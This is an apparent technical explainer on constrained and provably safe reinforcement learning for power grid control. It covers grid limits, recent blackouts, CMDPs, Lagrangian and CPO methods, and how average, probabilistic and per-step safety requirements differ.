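# Constrained reinforcement learning and provable safety in power grid control

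## What does a grid controller have to keep within limits?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error to maximize reward. A power grid controller must also respect physical limits, and researchers have two main approaches to this. Constrained RL trains the controller to keep the average amount of violation at or below a set level. Provably safe control checks or corrects every action so that stated limits hold at every step, provided the model behind the proof is right. How much this difference matters depends on the limits and what happens when a controller breaks one.

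### Operators and their actions

Large power stations feed a high-voltage transmission grid, which carries power over long distances to the lower-voltage distribution grids that serve homes and businesses. A transmission operator keeps the flows on the main lines within limits. In most of Europe it also keeps supply equal to demand across its area; in North America, balancing authorities do that. The operator's main action is dispatch, which means setting how much each power station produces. If the planned dispatch would overload a line, the operator can redispatch, moving production from one station to another, or curtail, ordering a wind or solar farm to produce less.

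The controller can also open or close circuit breakers, which changes the paths available to the current and shifts flow from one line to another. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, point out that switching uses breakers the grid already has, whereas changing generation or demand often means paying someone. They say breakers can often withstand tens of thousands of operations. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), however, note a continuing debate about how often each component can switch without wear in *RL2Grid*, a set of simulated test problems they designed with French, German and British transmission operators.

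A distribution operator runs the local network. Much of its work is keeping voltage steady along feeders, the lines that run out to customers, and it can reroute power by switching them. It can adjust voltage using reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering net energy. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

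A microgrid is a small grid, such as a housing estate with solar panels and batteries, that can run alone if it loses its connection to the outside grid. Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022) model a microgrid in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*. At each step, its controller decides how fast each battery charges or discharges and how much power to buy from or sell to the outside grid. It does not control renewable output or local demand.

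These decisions run on very different timescales. According to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North America, the spinning mass of generators cushions a disturbance over the first 12 seconds. Automatic responses at power stations act over 10 to 60 seconds, central control signals over 1 to 10 minutes, and further reserves over 10 minutes to hours. Learned controllers often work at the slower end of this range. In RL2Grid, for example, the controller acts every five minutes through a simulated month.

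### Balance, frequency and reserve

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so supply has to match demand at every moment. A mismatch changes the frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which is nominally 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in most of North America. NERC compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain. When a large power station fails, the generators on the grid slow down together and the frequency drops. Governors sense the drop and automatically increase the generators' power. If that is not enough, relays automatically cut off blocks of customers, a last resort known as under-frequency load shedding. If shedding fails too, frequency collapses and the area blacks out.

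The spare capacity that fills such a gap is called reserve, and the operator must always hold a minimum amount. Great Britain's reserve fell short on 9 August 2019. According to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB Power System Disruption* (2019), the operator held 1,000 megawatts (MW), which matched the largest single source feeding the grid that day. Lightning then struck a transmission line. An offshore wind farm, a gas-fired power station and many small local generators dropped out in quick succession, and the grid lost about 2,100 MW in all. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, below the statutory minimum of 49.5 Hz, and relays cut off more than 1.1 million customers, which stopped the fall. Everyone had power again within 45 minutes, but train services took until 11 August to recover.

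Ramp limits restrict how fast a generator can change its output. If a controller orders a faster change, the generator can't keep up, and the difference becomes an imbalance between supply and demand. For example, if a controller counts on 200 MW more from a power station within five minutes and the station can add only 50 MW, the grid is 150 MW short.

Battery charge is similar, except that the mistake that causes a problem may have been made hours earlier. A battery cannot discharge when empty or charge when full, so a controller that sells its stored energy at noon may have nothing left for the evening. In a microgrid, this matters most when the connection to the main grid fails, because the batteries must then supply any demand that local generation cannot meet. Eichelbeck and colleagues therefore add a requirement that the batteries hold enough charge at every step to get through an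 outage of a set length.

### Voltage

Low voltage can stall motors, and voltage can collapse if power transfer exceeds a certain limit. High voltage can damage insulation, so generators and transformers disconnect automatically, which can make conditions worse for the equipment still running.

Voltage rose out of limits on 28 April 2025, when continental Spain and Portugal blacked out. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes a cascade. Generators that absorb reactive power hold voltage down, so each group that disconnected because of high voltage pushed the voltage higher for the rest. Three groups, of 355, 727 and 928 MW, disconnected within 20 seconds. Spain had more shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) than it was using, but staff connected them manually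 and had no time to add the rest. Automatic load shedding started but could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage. Shedding load tends to raise voltage further, because lightly loaded lines push it up.

Spain's 400-kilovolt (kV) grid could at times run at up to 435 kV, which left little margin before generators tripped. Portugal's ceiling was 420 kV. Three weeks later, North Macedonia blacked out after its grid had been running above a 420 kV limit. ENTSO-E (2026) found that the overvoltage there tripped every transformer between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks.

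### Overloaded lines

Current heats a line and makes it sag, which can damage the line or bring it dangerously close to whatever is beneath it. Because heating takes time, a line can carry more than its continuous rating for a while. NERC's *System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification* gives the example of a line with a continuous rating of 800 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of loading that includes reactive power). The line may carry up to 900 MVA for four hours and up to 950 MVA for 15 minutes, and the operator must never plan for more than 950 MVA. Idaho National Laboratory's *POWER Variable Ratings* (2024) gives similar durations for emergency ratings in general, with 15 to 30 minutes for short-term ratings and two to four hours for long-term ones. RL2Grid uses a cruder rule, in which the simulator disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than two five-minute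 steps.

A brief overload is often tolerable, and operators plan on it. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, accept that some line and voltage limits can be exceeded for a short time, but they hold that most grid limits, including power balance, apply at every instant. An island, a part of the grid that has lost every connection to the rest, has the least room for error because it must balance supply and demand alone from the moment it separates.

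### The N-1 criterion

Under the N-1 criterion, operators must run the grid so that it would stay within limits after the loss of any single listed component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator.

Suppose two identical lines supply a city, each with a continuous rating of 100 MW and a 15-minute rating of 120 MW. If each carries 70 MW, both are within limits, but the grid already violates the N-1 criterion because the failure of one line would leave the other carrying 140 MW, which is above even its 15-minute rating. If each carries 55 MW, a failure would leave the other carrying 110 MW, which is acceptable as long as the operator can reduce the flow to 100 MW within 15 minutes.

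NERC applies the same reasoning to its 800 MVA line. Even if the line is carrying only 500 MVA, the operator must act immediately if a calculation indicates that one failure elsewhere would push it to 975 MVA. If the failure would push it to 925 MVA, the operator may wait as long as there is a workable 15-minute plan. A controller that checks only present flows would not detect a problem in either case.

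The N-1 criterion covers one loss at a time, but the Czech grid suffered more than one on 4 July 2025. Regional planners had considered the grid N-1 secure, according to the ICS Investigation Expert Panel's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025). Just before the incident, the operator's model predicted that if a certain 400 kV line failed, one 220 kV line would be loaded to 98.2% of its rating. The 400 kV line failed at 11:51. A boiler fault then shut down a power station in the same area, smaller generators disconnected, and more power had to flow in from outside. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) attributes the growing overloads to this unexpected loss of generation.

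The load on the 220 kV line rose to 126% of its rating and then to 143%, and the line stayed overloaded for more than seven minutes. A nearby transformer ran at about 120%, which the operator's rules allowed for up to three hours. Then the operator switched off the overloaded line. Three seconds later a second connection tripped, and the last one tripped within a tenth of a second after that, leaving the area an island about 1,800 MW short of power. The area collapsed within 780 milliseconds, before load shedding could make up the shortfall. The country lost 2,300 MW of load, 28% of its consumption at the time.

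### Reinforcement learning in a grid

At each step, an RL controller receives the state, a list of measurements such as line loadings, generator outputs and demand. It then picks an action, such as moving a line to a different connection point in a substation, and receives a reward, a numerical score for the result. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, for picking an action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish. In RL2Grid, an episode lasts a month of five-minute steps, or more than 8,000 decisions, unless the grid collapses first.

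The designers choose the reward. In RL2Grid it is a weighted sum of three terms:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

The survival term adds reward for each step that the grid stays up, the overload term falls as lines approach and pass their capacity, and the cost term penalises redispatch and energy losses. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. It aims to maximise the sum of rewards over an episode, averaged over all the ways the episode could go, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Because this is an average, a policy can score very well and still do something dangerous in a rare case.

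A controller still learning by trial and error would cause blackouts on a live grid, so developers train it on a simulator, a program that calculates the flows and voltages following each action. RL2Grid uses a simulator from RTE, the French transmission operator. Su and colleagues found that training on real equipment is rare and mostly confined to low-risk settings, such as building energy systems.

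Operators still have reasons to be interested in RL. Wind, solar power and storage make the grid harder to predict and add to the calculations behind every decision, while a trained neural network produces its output quickly. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory puts the number of plausible grid scenarios in the billions and complains that operators analyse only a few. This is an argument for fast learned models in general rather than for RL in particular.

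Many substations have two busbars, the conductors to which equipment connects, and the operator can switch each line, generator and load to either one. Each extra element therefore roughly doubles the number of arrangements. A substation in RL2Grid with seven elements has 55 possible actions, and a single substation in its larger grids can have more than 65,000 configurations. Even the simpler problem of choosing which lines to open is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and *Reinforcement Learning versus Optimization for Optimal Transmission Switching* (2026) reports that solution time grows exponentially with the number of lines. Simulating more candidate actions before choosing one makes the choice safer but slower, according to *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026). Marchesini and colleagues report that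 human operators currently change the layout by hand, based on what has worked before.

A fast answer is of little use to an operator who cannot rely on it. Researchers disagree about whether grids need a formally verified guarantee of safety or whether a low enough probability of breaking a limit would do. Eichelbeck and colleagues wrote in 2022 that constrained RL provides only "a probabilistic notion of safety", whereas the safety of a power system "should be certifiable", meaning that formal methods can verify it.

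## What does constrained reinforcement learning promise?

Constrained RL is meant to keep average constraint violations within a budget that the designers set before training, but it doesn't limit violations on any particular day. Training algorithms meet the budget only approximately, and many of their theoretical guarantees apply to an average of all the policies that training produces, not to the single policy an operator would install.

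### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers usually write the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has states, actions and a reward, as in ordinary RL, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. It adds a cost, a second number that the controller receives at each step and that measures rule-breaking. If a policy $\pi$ receives reward $r_t$ and cost $c_t$ at step $t$, its expected return and expected total cost are

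$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]$$

The task is to find the policy with the highest return among those that stay within a cost budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget, such as one for voltage and one for line loading.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five-minute steps, an overload 24 hours into an episode counts for about 6% as much as one at the start, and overloads in the second week of a month-long episode barely count. For a fixed period such as a day, designers can set $\gamma$ to 1 so that every step counts equally. If each overloaded step has a cost of 1, then $d = 0.5$ allows an average of one overloaded step every two days.

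*Augmented Lagrangian-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Distribution System Volt/VAR Control* (Chen, 2024) treats voltage control on a distribution grid as a constrained reinforcement learning problem. The state consists of the active power, reactive power and voltage at each point of the network. The action sets the reactive power output of inverters and similar devices. The reward is higher when the wires lose less power, and the cost is the total amount by which voltages lie outside their limits. The device limits need no budget, because the controller can only choose outputs that the devices can produce.

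If a CMDP is small and all its probabilities are known, a linear program can solve it exactly. The unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and both return and cost are weighted sums of those frequencies. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits Eitan Altman with proving in 1999 that such a problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, although that policy may have to choose between actions at random. A real grid has far too many states for a linear program, so researchers turn to learning.

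### What the budget permits

Suppose a controller runs for 100 days, with 50 overloaded steps on one day and none on the others. It averages 0.5 overloaded steps a day, which is within the budget. A second controller that overloads a line for one step every other day has the same average, so the CMDP treats the two as equally safe. An operator would consider the first less safe, because 50 steps last more than four hours. If those steps were consecutive and all on one line, the RL2Grid simulator would disconnect that line long before they ended.

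Averages hide bad episodes in practice. *Saute RL* (2022) tests a simulated car that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Under one constrained method, the average cost per episode during training was 16.65, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of 64 or more.

The choice of cost also affects what the constraint limits. A count of overloaded steps treats a line at 101% of its rating the same as a line at 143%. If the cost is the size of the overload, a long, slight overload can have the same total cost as a short, severe one. Su and colleagues report that some grid studies relax limits on voltage and battery charge that apply at every instant into a discounted budget, but warn that such budgets may not capture every safety requirement.

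### Why a fixed penalty does not work

A simpler approach is to train the policy on $r - \lambda c$ with a fixed weight $\lambda$. This formula does not include the budget $d$. The weight only sets how much reward offsets one unit of cost, and the same weight can lead to more or less rule-breaking depending on the grid.

Suppose an operator can choose between a cautious dispatch plan that never overloads a line and a cheap one that saves €1,000 a day but causes two overloaded steps a day. If the penalty is below €500 per overloaded step, the best-scoring policy uses the cheap plan every day and exceeds the budget of 0.5 overloaded steps a day by a factor of four. If the penalty is above €500, it never uses the cheap plan, and the operator loses savings that the budget would have allowed. To find the €500 threshold in advance, the designers would need to know how much each plan saves and how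 often it overloads a line, but they are training the policy because they don't know this.

Even a penalty of exactly €500 does not ensure that training finds the best policy within the budget. That policy picks the cheap plan at random on one day in four, which gives a cost of 0.5 and saves €250 a day on average. But at €500 the two plans and every mixture of them score the same, so the score does not steer training towards the right mixture. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a problem with three locations. A robot must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves achieves this, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that training finds a policy that meets these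 requirements.

Experiments show that results are sensitive to the penalty weight. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a circle and penalised it for leaving a safe zone. Its safety violations were very high with a weight of 1, and it never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of a range of weights on five simulated tasks. The largest weight that preserved more than 75% of the unpenalised return was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

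A designer could instead choose a very large weight to be safe. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy satisfy the constraint, provided the state also records the cost so far. However, the threshold depends on the returns of optimal policies, which nobody knows before solving the problem. A weight far above the threshold also tends to produce a policy that does very little.

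### A Lagrangian method, step by step

A Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training. It is based on the function

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

which the algorithm tries to raise by changing the policy and lower by changing the weight. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator for a number of episodes, recording rewards and costs.
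2. Calculate the average cost per episode.
3. Improve the policy by ordinary RL, using $r - \lambda c$ as the reward.
4. Update the weight: new weight = max(0, old weight + step size × (measured cost − $d$)).

Suppose the weight starts at 0, the step size is 0.1 and the budget is 0.5. In the first round the measured cost is 2.5, which is 2.0 over budget, so the weight rises to 0.2. In the second round the cost is 1.5, and the weight rises to 0.3. In the third round the cost is 0.3, which is 0.2 under budget, so the weight falls to 0.28. The maximum in the formula keeps the weight from becoming negative, because a negative weight would reward the policy for breaking limits.

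Because step 3 is ordinary RL, the method works with almost any RL algorithm. A popular choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. PPO uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action turns out than the policy's average. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian needs only small code changes, because it replaces the usual advantage with the reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times the cost advantage. Su and colleagues describe Lagrangian methods as the most common kind of safe RL in power systems, but add that these methods cannot guarantee strict compliance.

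The weight tends to react late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the update is what engineers call integral control, since the weight is a running total of how far the cost has been over budget. In the example above, the weight kept rising in the second round even though the cost had dropped from 2.5 to 1.5. The weight peaks just as the cost comes back within budget, so it pushes the cost down further than necessary. It then drifts down until the policy starts breaking limits again.

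Stooke and colleagues added two terms to the update, one for how far the cost currently exceeds the budget and one for how fast that excess is changing, and reported less oscillation. The benefit may depend on the task. In the tests reported in *Saute RL*, Stooke and colleagues' method did not differ significantly from a standard Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate the disturbance that noise and policy changes cause and subtract its effect. They also start with a budget near the policy's current cost and gradually tighten it to $d$. Their method cut the violation rate by up to 74% on standard robot benchmarks. They prove that their error in estimating the disturbance is smaller than under integral control if the disturbance does not change too fast, but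 the theorem does not bound the trained policy's cost.

Some researchers give each state its own weight, so the penalty can be high near a hazard and low elsewhere. A neural network has to supply all these weights, which makes the oscillation worse. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a steadier version and proves that the weights converge under standard assumptions, but this convergence does not bound how often the policy breaks a limit.

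### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to respect the budget at every update, not just at the end of training. At each update, it looks for the best new policy within a trust region, the set of policies that differ only slightly from the current one, without carrying over a weight from the previous update. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are. Its average over the states that the current policy visits must be no more than a small number $\delta$.

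The reason for staying close is that the algorithm only has data from the current policy $\pi_k$. It estimates the cost of a candidate $\pi$ by assuming that $\pi$ would visit the same states as $\pi_k$ but act differently in them. The update then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[A(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[A_C(s,a)] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

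where $A$ and $A_C$ are the reward and cost advantages under the current policy. Since the new policy will in fact visit somewhat different states, its true cost can exceed the estimate. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the excess:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The bound allows the policy to exceed the cost limit after every update, and the allowed excess can be very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it is about 140. If no step can cost more than 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound adds no restriction in this case.

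The bound also assumes that the algorithm solves the update exactly. In practice, it estimates return and cost from samples and approximates both as linear near the current policy. If these errors push the policy so far over the cost limit that no policy in the trust region complies, the algorithm ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by including in the cost the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state within a set time.

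In tests, CPO kept the cost close to its limit for most of training, while a Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. With the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian policy stayed roughly within the limit until about update 350, when the robot learned to run. Costs then spiked before the penalty weight could adjust. Starting with a weight of 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit, but could greatly reduce reward.

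Grid researchers have used CPO for voltage control. Su and colleagues place it among methods that satisfy constraints "at every step". A step here is one policy update during training, not five minutes of grid operation, and CPO still constrains an expected total at each update.

### Which policy do the theorems cover?

The two dispatch plans also show how Lagrangian training can end with a policy that exceeds the budget. While the weight is below €500, the best policy uses the cheap plan every day. Its constraint cost is 2, so the next update raises the weight by 1.5 times the step size. While the weight is above €500, the best policy uses the cautious plan. Its constraint cost is 0, so the update lowers the weight by 0.5 times the step size. The weight keeps crossing €500, and in the long run one update in four uses the cheap plan. The constraint cost averaged over all updates is 0.5, which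 is exactly the budget, but each individual policy has a cost of either 2 or 0. If training stops on the cheap plan, the operator gets a controller whose constraint cost is four times the budget.

Chen, Dong and Wang (2021) prove a typical theorem of this kind in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. After $T$ updates with a shrinking step size, the constraint violation is at most proportional to $\log(T)/\sqrt{T}$, so reducing this bound tenfold takes more than a hundred times as many updates. If the step size stays constant, an error remains however long training runs. The result applies to a mixture policy, which picks one of the $T$ policies at random at the start and follows it throughout. They note that without averaging, training never converges on some problems. In small problems, one can turn the mixture into a single policy, but only by working out how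 often the mixture takes each action in each state.

The theorem also requires at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. Costs cannot be negative, so the theorem does not apply to a budget of zero, which would mean no violations at all and might be what a safety engineer most wants.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the weight part of the state, train a policy that can respond to any weight, and keep updating the weight while the controller is in service. With the two dispatch plans, the controller would switch to the cautious plan after exceeding the budget and switch back later. They prove that the average cost over a single, endless run stays within budget with probability one. Unlike a bound on expected cost, this guarantee covers the run that actually happens, but it doesn't limit how far over budget the controller can be by any given date. *Learning Infinite-Horizon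 Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) takes a related approach by including a record of past costs in the state. It bounds the total violation during learning and the regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy.

Other researchers have changed the algorithm so that the final policy itself converges. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, which stops the policy from jumping between extremes. The paper proves that the final policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of both the best return and the budget after roughly $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ policy-gradient calculations, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many calculations. Unlike most earlier results for final policies, the proof does not assume that an episode could start in any state.

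Their theorem covers policies stored as a table, with an entry for every state and action. It extends to log-linear policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of features, if those features describe the problem well enough. It does not cover deep neural networks, which most learned grid controllers use. Even where it applies, it guarantees only that the expected cost is within $\varepsilon$ of the budget, so a single day could still have 50 overloaded steps.

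### Errors in sampling and learning

Training relies on measured costs, and rare violations are hard to measure. If the policy causes 50 overloaded steps on one day in 100, a batch of 20 simulated days will contain no bad day 82% of the time, and the measured cost will be zero. If the bad day comes once in 50 days, the policy is at twice its budget, but 67% of batches will still contain no violation, and the update will then lower the weight. Larger batches help, but rarer events require more simulation.

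Neural networks add further errors. Many algorithms train one network to predict the future cost of each action, and if its predictions are too low, the policy learns to favour actions that break limits. A policy network may also be too simple to represent any policy that both performs well and stays within budget. The expected cost is an average over simulated conditions, so a policy that complies exactly in the simulator can exceed its budget on a real grid where the weather changes faster or equipment fails more often.

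The budget usually applies to the finished policy, so a controller may break limits many times while learning. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) attributes this to the weight, which may be too low at any point in training to produce a safe policy. These violations matter if learning continues on the live grid, as it does with Chen's voltage controller. That controller first trains offline on an approximate model and historical data to make the online stage safer.

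### A cone-constrained method

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, November 2026) proposes a method that scores risk from 0 to 1, with higher scores for larger or earlier violations. It has no cost budget or adjustable Lagrangian weight. At each update, the algorithm calculates the direction of policy change that raises return fastest and the one that lowers risk fastest. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other, then adds what is left. The name comes from the cone of directions that such sums can produce.

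They prove two results. First, if the algorithm knows both directions exactly and takes small enough steps, every update in which the directions conflict raises the expected return and lowers the expected risk score. Second, under a further assumption about how steeply risk falls, the policy needs only a bounded number of updates to get within a chosen tolerance of the lowest risk that its network can achieve, and it stays there. That lowest risk may still be well above zero. In practice, the algorithm estimates both directions from samples. The analysis also assumes that the state and action completely determine the next state, whereas demand, wind and equipment failures on a grid are partly random.

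On four simulated robot tasks, the method had violation rates of 0.3% to 4.9% late in training, compared with 3.3% to 48.5% for PPO-Lagrangian and 4.8% to 50.2% for CPO.

A low risk score also doesn't mean that a violation is unlikely. In the simplest version, where each state is either safe or unsafe, the score is the expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps before the first violation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a score of 0.05 could mean a 5% chance of an immediate violation, with no violation otherwise, or a violation that is certain to happen after 298 steps, which is just over a day on a grid with five-minute steps.

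## How do limits on average, with high probability and at every step differ?

A designer can require a controller to meet a limit on average, with high probability or at every step. Each requirement can be written as a CMDP with a suitable cost and budget, and the budget is zero if the limit must hold at every step. In practice, the requirements differ in how much violation they allow and in whether a designer can show from training samples that a policy meets them.

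### Six requirements

Let $T$ be the number of steps in a period, such as the 288 five-minute steps in a day. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the grid breaks a limit at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, so that $N = \sum_t c_t$ is the number of steps with a violation. A designer could impose any of the following requirements, listed roughly from loosest to strictest.

| Requirement | Formula | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
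| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}[N] \le d$ | Any number of violations on a bad day, if other days make up for it |
| Conditional value at risk | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(N) \le d$ | A very bad day, if the worst $1-\alpha$ share of days averages $d$ or less |
| Chance constraint per step | $P(c_t = 1) \le \delta$ for each $t$ | Violations at a share $\delta$ of all steps, year after year |
| Joint chance constraint | $P(N \ge 1) \le \delta$ | Violations of any number and size on a share $\delta$ of days |
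| Probability one | $P(N = 0) = 1$ | Violations in events to which the model gives zero probability |
| Every disturbance in a set $W$ | $c_t = 0$ for all $t$ and all $w \in W$ | Violations after a disturbance outside $W$ |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of $N$ over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of days. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give a formula that an algorithm can estimate from samples:

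$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(N) = \min_{\nu}\left(\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(N-\nu,\,0)]\right)$$

The two controllers above both average 0.5 overloaded steps a day, but the first has 50 overloaded steps on one day in 100 and the second has one every other day. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the first has a CVaR of 10, because its worst five days in 100 contain 50 overloaded steps between them, while the second has a CVaR of 1. The second does worse under a joint chance constraint, because it has overloads on 50% of days and the first on only 1%. If overloads are equally likely at any time of day, both controllers break a limit at 0.17% of steps, so they do equally well under a per-step chance constraint. The choice between CVaR and a joint chance constraint therefore depends on whether the operator is more worried about long overloads or about having any at all.

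A guarantee that a policy will satisfy a limit with probability one holds only under the assumed probability model. If a simulator never makes a transformer fail, a policy can have zero probability of violating a limit in that simulator and still violate it when a real transformer fails. A requirement that the limit hold for every disturbance in a stated set needs no probabilities, but it does not cover disturbances outside the set. The N-1 criterion is a requirement of this kind, and its set consists of the losses of single components. The Czech incident of July 2025 fell outside that set.

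### From a budget to a probability

A cost budget can imply a chance constraint. If any step breaks a limit, $N$ is at least 1. So $N$ is never smaller than an indicator that equals 1 when the day contains a violation and 0 when it does not. The expected value of that indicator is the probability of a violation, which gives

$$P(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N] \le d$$

With a budget of 0.01 overloaded steps a day, the chance of any overload on a given day is at most 1%. A budget of 1 or more doesn't limit this chance, since no probability exceeds 1. With a budget of zero, the chance of a violation is zero. The bound for positive budgets holds only if the cost counts overloaded steps. If the cost is the size of the overload, a zero budget still rules out violations, but a small positive budget could allow a tiny overload at every step.

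In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) use this argument to turn a joint chance constraint into a budget that ordinary constrained RL can handle. To keep the chance of a violation at or below $\delta$, they require the policy to stay within limits on an average of at least $1 - \delta/T$ of steps. For a 1% chance per day and $T = 288$ steps, that is 99.9965% of steps. Their theorem assumes that some policy has a daily violation chance of at most $\delta/T$, or about 0.0035%, which is 288 times lower than the 1% target. Such a policy would fit the budget even if it broke a limit at all 288 steps of every day with a violation.

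The budget is stricter than the chance constraint it replaces. The controller with rare, long overloads breaks a limit on only 1% of days but averages 0.5 violating steps a day, 50 times the budget of 0.01. Ruling out such policies can reduce reward. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) proves that the reduction is at most about $\lambda\delta$, where $\lambda$ measures how fast the best return rises as the budget constraint loosens. The proof assumes that the policy network can represent any policy. When $\delta$ is zero, the budget and the chance constraint are equivalent.

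A designer can avoid this loss by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation of the day and 0 to any later ones. The state must include a flag that records whether a violation has already happened. The total cost is 1 on any day with a violation and 0 on any other day, so its expected value equals the probability of a violation. A CMDP with this cost and a budget of $\delta$ expresses a joint chance constraint exactly.

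### Why a zero budget is hard to learn

A CMDP can express strict safety with a budget of zero, but a learning algorithm has to estimate the cost from samples. In a Lagrangian method with a zero budget, the weight rises when a batch of simulated days contains a violation and otherwise stays the same. It never falls, because the measured cost is never below zero. If a policy breaks a limit on one day in 10,000 and each batch has 20 days, the weight rises only about once in 500 updates.

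A policy's randomness can also make it impossible to reduce the probability of breaking a limit to zero. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal without touching any of five obstacles. Its policy drew each velocity from a normal distribution, which gives every velocity some chance, so no choice of the trained parameters could make the probability of touching an obstacle exactly zero.

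### How discounting weakens the link

The link between the budget and the probability of a violation depends on counting every step equally. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500, about 42 hours in, adds only $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$ to the cost. A policy that is certain to break a limit at that step, and at no other, therefore fits a budget of 0.01. Without discounting, the same budget would keep the chance of a violation to at most 1%. A zero budget still rules out violations in principle, because every step keeps some weight, but the weights soon become too small to affect training.

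Paternain and colleagues show how much tighter a discounted budget has to be:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, P(c_t = 1) \le \gamma^{T}\delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(\text{any violation up to step } T) \le \delta$$

This holds because every step up to $T$ has a weight of at least $\gamma^T$. To limit the chance of a violation to 1% over one day, the discounted budget must be about 0.00055. For 30 days it must be about $2 \times 10^{-40}$, and nobody could run enough simulated episodes to measure a cost that small. The guarantee also doesn't cover any steps after $T$.

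A limit on discounted cost does not necessarily limit the long-run average either, as *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* notes. Suppose a policy stays within limits for a week and then violates one at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, its expected total discounted cost is about 0.00000016, but its long-run average is one violation per step, the highest possible.

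### How small chances add up over a year

A per-step chance constraint can look strict and still allow frequent violations. Suppose a controller has a 0.0001 chance of breaking a limit at each five-minute step. A year has 105,120 steps, so the expected number of violating steps is about 10.5. If steps are independent, the chance of getting through the year without a violation is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{105{,}120} \approx 0.00003$$

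At least one violation is therefore almost certain. To bring the yearly chance below 1%, the chance per step has to be about one in ten million.

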